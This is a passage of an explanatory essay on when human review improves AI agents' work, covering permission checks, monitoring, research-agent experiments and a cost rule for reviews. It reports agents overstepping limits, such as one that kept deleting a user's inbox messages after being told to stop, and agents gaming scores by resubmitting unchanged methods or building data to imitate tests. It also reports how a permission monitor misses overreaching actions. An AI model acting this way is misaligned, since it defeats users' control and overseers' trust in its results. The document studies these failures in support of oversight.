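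The check's error rate is uncertain too. In Anthropic's March report, it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system missed 81% of overreaching actions in an April test using requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Anthropic has strengthened the system since then.

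In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The check has to infer what the user meant, which she already knows. Private information of this kind lets a person improve on an AI, provided she reads the approval prompt.

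Anthropic said in March that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if users closely examine a few such changes, but it would be hard to defend if requests to approve those changes were mixed in with hundreds of routine prompts.

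### From approving to monitoring

As people gain experience with agents, they tend to stop approving each action and start watching the work instead, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked this change in Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

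The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and typically lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which people give the agent more freedom but step in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions were rarely described as attempts to prevent harm. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Much of this usefully tells the agent something it doesn't know. But the statistician, for example, doesn't need to approve any commands to point out that the hospital changed its records in 2023.

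The study doesn't show that monitoring is safer than approving, because it didn't measure how much harm either group prevented. Interruptions may have risen partly because users turned off the prompts. Refusing an action at a prompt doesn't count as an interruption, but users without prompts have to interrupt to object. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

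Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less evidently didn't prevent better results, but it may not have caused them, since the product was improving over the same months.

A person can also supervise actively without checking anything that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. They readily found faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the available tests, they often missed the fault and felt highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. If users mostly interrupt when something looks wrong, a higher rate of interruptions is weak evidence that they are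 catching errors in work that looks correct.

Monitoring also depends on the agent stopping in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was part of the conversation, and no separate control enforced it. Such actions may be rare, however. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Only an approval prompt or an automatic block can prevent those mistakes, because interrupting the agent afterward is too late.

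## At which points in a research project does a person's input improve the result?

An agent rarely does anything in a research project as final as deleting a database. The serious mistakes are usually choices, such as asking a vague question or picking a design that can't answer it, because everything the agent does afterwards depends on them. A person who reads only the finished paper finds such a mistake after the agent has spent the time and money. But if she has to approve every step, she mostly reviews steps where nothing went wrong.

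### The stages of an AI-run study

An AI-run study goes through much the same stages as any other. In the hospital study, each could go wrong in its own way:

| Stage | What the agent does | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Turns the request into something it can measure | Counts planned second operations as readmissions |
| Literature | Finds and screens earlier work | Misses a trial that already tested follow-up calls |
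| Hypothesis | Makes a prediction that the data could refute | Predicts an effect too small for the data to show |
| Design | Chooses the comparison, data and tests | Compares patients who answered the phone with those who didn't |
| Code | Writes the analysis | Counts some patients twice when merging tables |
| Runs | Runs the code and repairs crashes | Drops a ward whose records cause an error |
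| Analysis | Decides what the numbers mean | Credits the calls with a drop caused by the 2023 recording change |
| Write-up | Drafts and checks the paper | Claims that calls would work at every hospital |

The stages of a research project don't always happen in a strict order. If the results are weak, an agent may change the experiment and run it again, or go back and form a new hypothesis. Some mistakes take far more work to fix than others. Toning down an exaggerated conclusion takes minutes, but a bad comparison group means redoing everything from the design onwards.

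### Seven schedules for human input

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of human input affects the result. The system divides a study into 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations. It tried to write a paper on each of ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

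| Stages with human input | Papers completed | Mean score of completed papers | Accepted, out of ten topics | Mean score if a missing paper gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Three gates: literature screening, design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Six targeted points: literature screening, hypothesis, design, analysis, draft, final quality check | 8 | 7.27 | 7 | 6.0 |
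| Eight stages at phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 | 3.7 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Early only: literature screening, hypothesis, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Late only: analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 | 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues calculate the acceptance rate from completed papers only, which gives 87.5% with six targeted inputs and 25% with none. In the last two columns, a topic without a paper counts as a failure.

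In the original averages, six targeted inputs scored about two points higher than approval at every stage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to early input, which made the experiment feasible, and late input, which made the paper's claims match its measurements. On a topic about combining several models, for example, early input cut the plan from 240 combinations of settings to 60 and named suitable statistical tests.

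Neither early nor late input was enough alone. With only early input, the agent had a workable experiment but could still overstate its findings, and when input came only late, there was sometimes nothing to correct. Across the seven schedules, 13 of the 70 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable results.

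Fixing both problems could help much more than fixing one if a paper passes only when the experiment works and the claims are sound. If an unattended agent managed each of these 45% of the time, about 20% of its papers would pass. Human input that raised one of the two rates to 85% would increase the share that pass to 38%, and raising both would increase it to 72%. The actual counts were two acceptances with no input, three with early or late input, and seven with both.

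The three gates also fit this explanation, since they covered both ends of the project and led to five acceptances. The phase-boundary schedule does not fit, because it included input at eight stages throughout the project but only three of its papers passed.

### Eight methods with identical results

One of the ten topics, T10, shows how a study can fail without crashing. The agent had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data as a test. The methods divide the data differently, and a useful study would show which ones give more biased estimates with small samples.

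Without human input, the agent tested eight methods and reported exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them. Different methods would hardly ever agree so perfectly on small samples, so the experiment had almost certainly failed to measure what it was meant to. But the code had run, and the agent wrote a complete paper, which scored 4. The system tries to prevent invented results by comparing the numbers in a paper with a record of what the experiments produced. The zeros passed this check because the experiment had produced them.

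In the run with targeted input, the agent had guidance to check three things: that the methods gave different results, that a slow method called leave-one-out would finish in time, and that everything claimed in the paper was in the logs. The agent compared nine procedures, found differences between them and described the study's limits, and its paper scored 8.

A person may not have been necessary, though. In the unattended run, an automatic checker warned that the methods' results were identical and had no variance, but the run continued. The system would have caught the problem if that warning had stopped the run. In the guided run, AI critics also asked whether the design could detect any differences, so they may account for some of the improvement. The human guidance was mostly that a comparison without differences can't answer the question, which someone could write down once and apply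 to every later study.

### How much depended on timing?

Seven of ten papers were accepted with targeted input and five of ten with approval at every stage, which is only weak evidence that targeted input is better. The system's results seem to vary by about that much by chance. Four runs with late input only produced no valid paper, compared with two unattended runs, even though both kinds were run the same way until the analysis stage. Unless the advice at that stage caused the extra failures, the difference is luck. The gap between targeted input and no input, seven acceptances to two, is harder to dismiss. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

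Liu and colleagues also used scripted input instead of live reviewers. The scripts for the six targeted points contained advice, but most of those for the schedule with input at every stage contained only approval. They audited 20 papers from the unattended and every-stage schedules and found the abstract in the wrong place in all 20, an error that anyone reading the pages would have noticed.

It is therefore unclear what the comparison between the two schedules measures. Liu and colleagues report that every schedule received the same content at the stages it covered. If so, the every-stage runs had all the advice from the six targeted points plus 17 other inputs, mostly approvals. The explanation offered is that these approvals added noise, but it is hard to see how permission to continue would make a paper worse. If the every-stage runs instead received approvals in place of some of the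 advice, the experiment compared advice with approval and can't show how often to intervene. Either way, the experiment didn't test an expert who reads every stage and comments only when she has something useful to add.

Even the number of interventions is unclear. The results table lists 6 for the targeted schedule and 23 for approval at every stage, which match the number of stages each covered, but the text gives 19 and 29. The higher numbers may include pauses that the system triggers when it is uncertain. Targeted input needs about a quarter or about two-thirds as many interventions as approval at every stage, depending on whether the table's or the text's figures are used.

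The scores are also a weak measure of scientific quality. In the T10 example, they came from the system's own final quality check, and the targeted runs also received advice at that stage. In a separate test without human input, Liu and colleagues removed the check against invented numbers. The number of papers scoring 5 or more rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

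Two further results suggest a smaller benefit from human input. On 25 topics, AI reviewers graded the code, runs and analysis against detailed criteria. The system scored 0.648 out of 1 with targeted input and 0.596 without any, and nearly four-fifths of that difference came from the analysis. When the unattended system made three attempts at each of the ten original topics and kept the best, its average score was 5.62, although only three papers reached 5. That average was higher than the one for a single attempt with human approval at every stage. A run costs $3 to $15, so two extra attempts may be cheaper than an hour of an expert's time.

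The experiment also can't show how much a person helps in choosing the question, because every topic came with a question. It gives reasonable support for advice at the start and end of a study, but little for the claim that fewer interventions are better than more.

### What people contributed in three real projects

In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues asked Claude Code to improve a method that uses a language model's internal workings to predict its decisions. The agent tried 78 versions in 25.5 hours and received 22 human inputs. Fifteen dealt with running the project, such as setting it up, restarting the agent after interruptions and making it keep a log. Three supplied or confirmed changes to the testing code, three concerned the direction of the research, and one enforced a rule.

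The researchers never suggested the specific changes that improved accuracy. Their most useful input came after 3 hours and 44 minutes, when 21 experiments had led to only small adjustments and progress had stalled. They told the agent to "try more radical approaches". It then tried generating simple candidate rules automatically, which produced the first version to beat the best existing method in its development tests. But at ten and a half hours, they encouraged it to look for ground-breaking ideas, and it spent four and a half hours on approaches that all made the results worse.

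The first nudge may not account for all of the improvement either. From the 22nd experiment on, the agent also used testing code that the researchers had rewritten to run five times faster.

People can also improve a project in a less obvious way, by deciding what the agent may change, even if they contribute no ideas. The researchers let the agent change files outside its own program, which made two of its later improvements possible. They also stopped it from altering the test inputs, which the rules of the task forbade. Altering them might have produced a higher score that no longer measured what the researchers wanted to know.

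The researchers deliberately gave no scientific advice about methods, so the log isn't evidence that such advice would have been useless. The final version beat the best existing method by only one or two percentage points, mostly within the margin of error, and an expert with a better idea might have achieved more.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a much longer plateau. Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly a hundred changes to an image-recognition model, one at a time, and kept only those that improved accuracy. The first change produced about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. After 13 changes, progress almost stopped. Only six of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points, and the last twelve all failed.

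The researchers then gave the agent access to scientific papers, told it to base its ideas on earlier work, and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of its proposals that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the model's accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the researchers did all three at once, it is impossible to say which of them helped.

The agent did not change its approach without help. In the last phase of the project, it repeatedly wrote that it should try a different kind of design, then proposed another small variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this caution to the rule of keeping only changes that brought an immediate improvement. An automatic check could also detect a plateau. If the agent had been set to call someone after eight failures in a row, it would have done so once during the first phase, four experiments before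 the phase ended.

People also recognised when earlier conclusions no longer applied. When the project moved to a larger model and a harder dataset, the agent kept its earlier settings until the researchers told it to tune them again. For example, blending training images had lowered accuracy on the first dataset but raised it by 0.77 points on the second.

Suggesting directions had less effect on the results. Before the last phase, the researchers listed five example designs to explore, and the agent tried versions of all five. Its best model in that phase used one of them, but only two of 18 changes helped, together raising accuracy by just 0.26 points.

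The nine human interventions in the project's record greatly understate how much work people did. During active periods, people also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and getting the agent moving again. If all ten weeks were active, that is 70 to 140 hours.

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) records 16 human interventions in a two-week study of copper-zinc alloys. Nine were approvals or decisions at turning points, such as whether to spend computing time on an extra series of calculations. One set the initial task and two changed the goal. The other four were technical corrections, which the team turned into reusable instructions, and none of those problems happened again. Reusable instructions save people from making the same correction in every project.

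The most important late correction came from an AI auditor. The draft's central claim was that the shape of a copper surface could reverse the effect of formate, a molecule attached to it. The auditor noticed that the surfaces also differed in how densely formate covered them. Further calculations showed that formate had the same effect on both surfaces when it was sparse, and that its effect reversed on one of them only at higher densities. Late human input was supposed to prevent this kind of overclaiming in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But this correction is one example from the company that built the system, and human experts still verified the paper's main claims.

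Each of the three logs describes a single project, with no matching run in which nobody intervened, so the logs show what people did but not how much it improved the results.

### Fruit flies and errors that look right

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how people check an agent's scientific work in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing whether agents could analyse data from fruit fly videos. Passi and Singh distinguish between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing its work afterwards.

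The team had to choose between brief instructions, which left more choices to the agent, and detailed ones that supplied intermediate steps and file conventions. In one small test, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but was more expensive to run. Writing them also requires someone to foresee what could go wrong, and takes time that delegation was meant to save. The team worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into its tests. That matters for measuring an agent's ability, but a scientist who only wants a correct analysis has no reason to hold back what she knows.

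In the monitoring example, the task was to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines rose and fell together, Ryo would spot the mistake within seconds. The check requires knowledge of how flies walk and a graph that shows the pattern.

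It could still miss a shift of a single video frame. Some programming languages count list items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs and the graph looks normal. The team didn't watch the agents continuously, so this example suggests what a person monitoring an agent should look for but doesn't show that she would catch errors in time.

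An audit found a different kind of error, in a result Ryo called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer was close enough to count as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only by retracing the agent's steps.

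Retracing those steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An audit also comes too late to save the computing time, although the team could run the analysis again.

An instruction to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the shortcut. The frame shift would be easier to catch with a short test video whose correct labels are known. Passi and Singh didn't measure how often each kind of check succeeded, so we can't tell from these cases which works best. But the cases do illustrate how a well-chosen view of the data can help a person apply what they know. At the hospital, a graph of readmissions by month might show a sudden drop in 2023, and the statistician would recognise the recording change without reading any code.

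### A detailed brief and a long run

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, recommend concentrating human effort at the beginning and end of a project. The researcher supplies the question, the criteria for success, the data and tools, and notes on what has already failed. The agent asks clarifying questions and writes a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent works alone for hours or days while keeping a detailed report. The researcher reads the report from time to time, changes the priorities if necessary, and checks the final results thoroughly.

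Between those points, the agent isn't supposed to stop and ask whether to continue. Zimmer and colleagues found that their agents kept asking even when the agents had a long list of tasks, so they added a rule to finish everything that doesn't need human input before reporting back. Other rules guard against errors that a person would otherwise have to find, such as changing two things in the same experiment or altering how the results are evaluated. The researchers based each rule on a failure they had seen.

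In one project, an agent worked for more than 20 hours without intervention. It ran over 40 experiments on how to train a language model and improved a standard measure of the model's predictions by about 5%.

This pattern matches the timing of the six targeted inputs, none of which came during coding or while experiments were running. However, the evidence for the pattern is a set of case studies by the people who designed it, and these did not compare it with other ways of working.

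The rule against stopping also makes the timing of the periodic reviews important because, as Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction. In the *Pando* project, a plateau was visible within four hours. In the image-recognition project, a typical experiment took two and a half hours, so the 29 mostly unsuccessful changes took about three days of computing. A researcher who checked every evening would have seen a whole day's experiments in the first project, but only a handful in the second. It may therefore make more sense to schedule reviews by the number of experiments completed than at fixed times.

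The final check can also take substantial work. In the 20-hour project, the agent found several recent papers with similar ideas and tested two of their methods against its own. Zimmer and colleagues still couldn't be sure that the agent's combination of changes was new. Before publishing it, they would need to search earlier work more thoroughly and test the method on other models and datasets.

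## Which research judgements are people still better at?

Advice at the start or end of a project helps only if the person giving it judges better than the agent would have. Researchers often call this judgement taste, but it covers at least four decisions. At the hospital, someone has to decide what is worth studying, such as whether follow-up calls matter more than earlier clinic appointments. Someone also has to choose which analysis to run next, and judge which proposal is good when the group has three and money for one. When the results arrive, someone has to decide whether they are evidence about the original question or only a similar one.

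*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides research taste into strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it). Nearly all the experiments so far have tested tactical taste.

### Choosing the next experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended problems in machine learning, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. To test the choice of experiments separately from coding skill, they had everyone describe each experiment in words to the same coding agent, which ran it and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

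They recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Their main measure was:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

A model that needs 20 hours to reach the score an expert reaches in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

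The multipliers behind the average often differ by orders of magnitude between problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of speed, have doubled only about every 15 months.

The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison is between a person alone and an AI alone. It doesn't show whether an expert could have improved Opus 5.5's choices.

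The experts were no more inventive than the AI models. An AI model compared the final submissions with published work and classified 72% of the experts' submissions as combinations of known methods, 20% as following an existing recipe and 8% as changes to a known method. It found no wholly new component in any of these, or in the 540 AI submissions it checked. Perhaps careful tuning works better than invention within 40 hours on one processor.

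### Ideas that agents can test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared how well people and agents propose methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a way to train the model, try it for about 30 minutes, see the score and propose something else.

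The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed, averaged over several tests. The average was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on just one test. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas after an average of six hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

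However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs all day. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison of people and agents. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for methods that do well on them, and people would refine the best methods.

Agents had already done well on a similar problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had them study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 would mean that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

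### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a judgement that has no automatic score. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

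The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the other models' scores could have come from guessing.

Skill at other work did not carry over. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

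Some of the models' errors come from applying the wrong standard. An AI wrote each proposal in response to a question, and the experts judging the proposals were told not to focus on how well they answered it. The models saw the same instructions but often judged by the answer anyway. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same test, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing. A model can score this low by consistently preferring the better answer, and hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

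Both the models and the researchers might have done better with more effort. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web.

### What expert labels can prove

The test measures how well a model predicts what experienced researchers prefer, which is useful if the model is to stand in for their feedback. But the researchers may be wrong, and the test can't show which of the 135 proposals would have led to good research because nobody carried them out.

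Before the discussions, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but resolving the different expectations would require running the experiments.

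A simple model shows what a given level of agreement could mean. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two experts each identify it with probability *q*, making unrelated errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% would be wrong. A model that matched 60% of the labels would be right on about 64% of pairs. At 53% agreement, each expert is right only about 62% of the time.

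But experts probably share some errors. If all ten researchers overrated a fashionable technique, they would agree more often without being right more often. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than the formula suggests.

The 77% figure also applies only to pairs on which a researcher had a strong opinion. It doesn't mean people can reliably choose between two decent proposals, which is the harder decision the hospital group would face.

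### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent whose ideas are scored automatically doesn't need to judge each one well, because it can try many and keep the best. Chen and colleagues' agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each kind of bad behaviour. The researchers supplied 30 ideas in total for seven of those behaviours, or about four each.

Suppose that 20% of an expert's ideas are excellent and 2% of an agent's are. The expert then has a 59% chance of producing at least one excellent idea in four, and the agent has a 96% chance in 160. Without the score, however, somebody has to search the agent's 160 ideas for an excellent one. Reading them at ten minutes each would take almost 27 hours, and a reader whose judgements are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip would probably still pick the wrong one.

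Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score more directly by hiding it on four of their problems. Models still knew the goal but had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures don't show that people would do better than Opus 5.0 when nobody can see a score.

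People may also look better on TASTE because the right answer there is what a similar researcher preferred. Researchers who have read the same papers and work in the same places should find that easier to predict. In the other two experiments, a method's score did not depend on anyone's opinion of it.

The results are compatible because agents do well when a quick test can correct their poor guesses. They do much less well when they have to recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it, though people haven't been shown to be very good at that either.

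### Does the result answer the question?

An agent can also mistake random variation in its score for progress. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, the strongest experts first repeated the same training run to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it couldn't tell a small improvement from luck. The hospital's agent would make the same mistake if it credited the phone calls with reducing readmissions by 0.3 percentage points when the rate normally varies by one point from month to month.

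Fixing this weakness may not require a person. An agent could follow a rule to repeat the first experiment several times. In a related test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and the model began writing down predictions and reasons to stop an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times higher, although the difference could be due to chance.

A researcher's intent is harder to write down as a rule. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the purpose of a task when they had a score to raise, and sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the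 test.

People know better than an agent what they wanted to find out, but they can't always tell whether they found it. Each run at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression. The statistician would know that a table of planned second operations doesn't answer her question, but she wouldn't notice the problem if the table were labelled only "readmissions".

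### Who decides what is worth doing?

None of these experiments tested the choice of research problem, because people had always chosen it in advance. The closest evidence comes from records of who makes which decisions in ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and listed its main decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

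*Atria Dawn* (2026) found a similar pattern in 769 records of tasks in which 56 people worked with agents to develop an AI model. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals and 85.5% of those about methods. Agents proposed the option in only 16.9% of decisions about goals, but in 55.4% of decisions about methods, an agent proposed the option and a person chose it.

These figures cover only who made each decision, so they can't be used to judge whether the person or the agent would have decided better. A person may choose the goal just because it is her project, and may approve the agent's suggestion without improving it.

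The link between expertise and success is more informative. The AI model in Anthropic's study also rated each user's apparent knowledge of the task and whether the session had succeeded. Sessions rated successful counted as verified successes if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code to show for it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

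Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough. That knowledge didn't have to be of programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On this evidence, a nurse who knows exactly what counts as a readmission might direct the hospital's agent almost as well as a programmer.

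However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the study doesn't show that expertise caused the success. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. If a session goes badly because the task is hard, the user may seem less knowledgeable than she is. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work, value and subject, but that can't remove this problem. A better test would measure people's knowledge beforehand and give them all the same tasks.

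*Atria Dawn* gives some idea of what knowledgeable people contribute. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks and said that human help had resolved 76% of these difficulties. Usually the person had supplied context, clarified the request, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. People took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. But the participants were describing their own usefulness, and nobody checked how often the agents would have recovered without help.

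### Do people widen the search?

*Atria Dawn* also argues that people can help even if their judgement is no better than the agents'. Copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so adding agents produces more attempts without exploring more directions. People with different backgrounds might notice what all the agents have missed.

Suppose that five agents each miss 30% of the promising directions. If their misses were unrelated, all five would miss the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. But if no agent can find 20% of the promising directions, and each also misses an eighth of the rest, then each still misses 30%, but together they miss 20%. A sixth agent would find none of those. A person who misses half of all promising directions does worse than any one agent, but if her misses are unrelated to theirs, adding her would cut the share that everyone misses from 20%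 to 10%.

The benefit of a human reviewer depends entirely on her missing different errors from the ones the agents miss. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason is that agents share weights, training and data, so many studies that seem to confirm one another may contain the same error. But Bowkis and colleagues also point out that human researchers share systematic biases. Models have learned from what those researchers wrote, so people and agents may well miss some of the same things.

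The developers of Atria Dawn saw the agents search narrowly. Most proposals were variations on a direction that a researcher had already set, and the same agent explored more widely when researchers guided it with their own questions and preferences. Similarly, the agent in the image-recognition project kept proposing small changes until people stepped in. Still, an agent that stays within a direction someone has given it may only be following instructions.

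The most direct test found no benefit from human ideas. Chen and colleagues started some runs from a researcher's idea, which the agents had to try first and could later abandon. These runs did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same survey of published methods, so the unguided runs also began with many human ideas. The agents also got a new score about every half hour, so a poor starting point wasted little time. A suggestion might help more where each experiment takes a month.

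An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026, a result that Baig and colleagues cite, so the argument also cannot rest on models being unable to find what people have overlooked. A person could still help by noticing different things, but so could a model from another company, which would cost far less. None of these studies compared a person with a second model.

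## Which steps deserve human review?

Even a person who notices what the agents miss can't review everything they produce. If the hospital's agents finish ten analyses a day and each has eight stages, the statistician has 80 stages a day that could be reviewed. The group can choose among them by comparing the probable benefit of each review with the time it would take.

### When a review pays for itself

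The earlier formula for overrides counted only right and wrong answers. With costs added, it becomes a rule for deciding whether to review a step. A review is worthwhile when:

*e*·*d*·*L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *e*)·*f*·*M*

As before, *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right outputs she makes wrong. *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, so the left side is the average loss that a review prevents. On the right side, *c* is the reviewer's time, *w* is the loss from waiting for her, and *M* is the loss each time she replaces a right output with a wrong one. *L*, *c*, *w* and *M* must all be in the same unit, such as hours of skilled work.

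Suppose that 15% of an agent's experiment designs are unsound, that a reviewer would catch 60% of those, and that running an unsound experiment wastes 40 hours. Reviewing a design then prevents an average of 3.6 wasted hours. Reading and waiting take 2 hours. If the reviewer also spoils 5% of the sound designs, losing 5 hours each time, that adds about 0.2 hours. Review therefore saves an average of about 1.4 hours per design.

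Reviewing a routine code edit can take more time than it saves. If 5% of edits are faulty, the reviewer catches half of those, and a missed fault takes 2 hours to fix later, a review saves an average of three minutes. A half-hour review would take ten times that long. It would save time on average only if a missed fault took more than 20 hours to fix.

An action that nobody can undo may deserve a review even if it almost never goes wrong. Suppose an agent asks to delete raw patient records, such requests are mistaken once in a thousand times, and replacing the records would take 10,000 hours. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes saves an average of 5 hours per request, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile, and it would be even if she caught only 5% of them. But if the group made a backup first, a mistake might take only 2 hours to fix, and catching half of the mistakes would save about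 four seconds per request. Making an action reversible can therefore take less effort than reviewing it.

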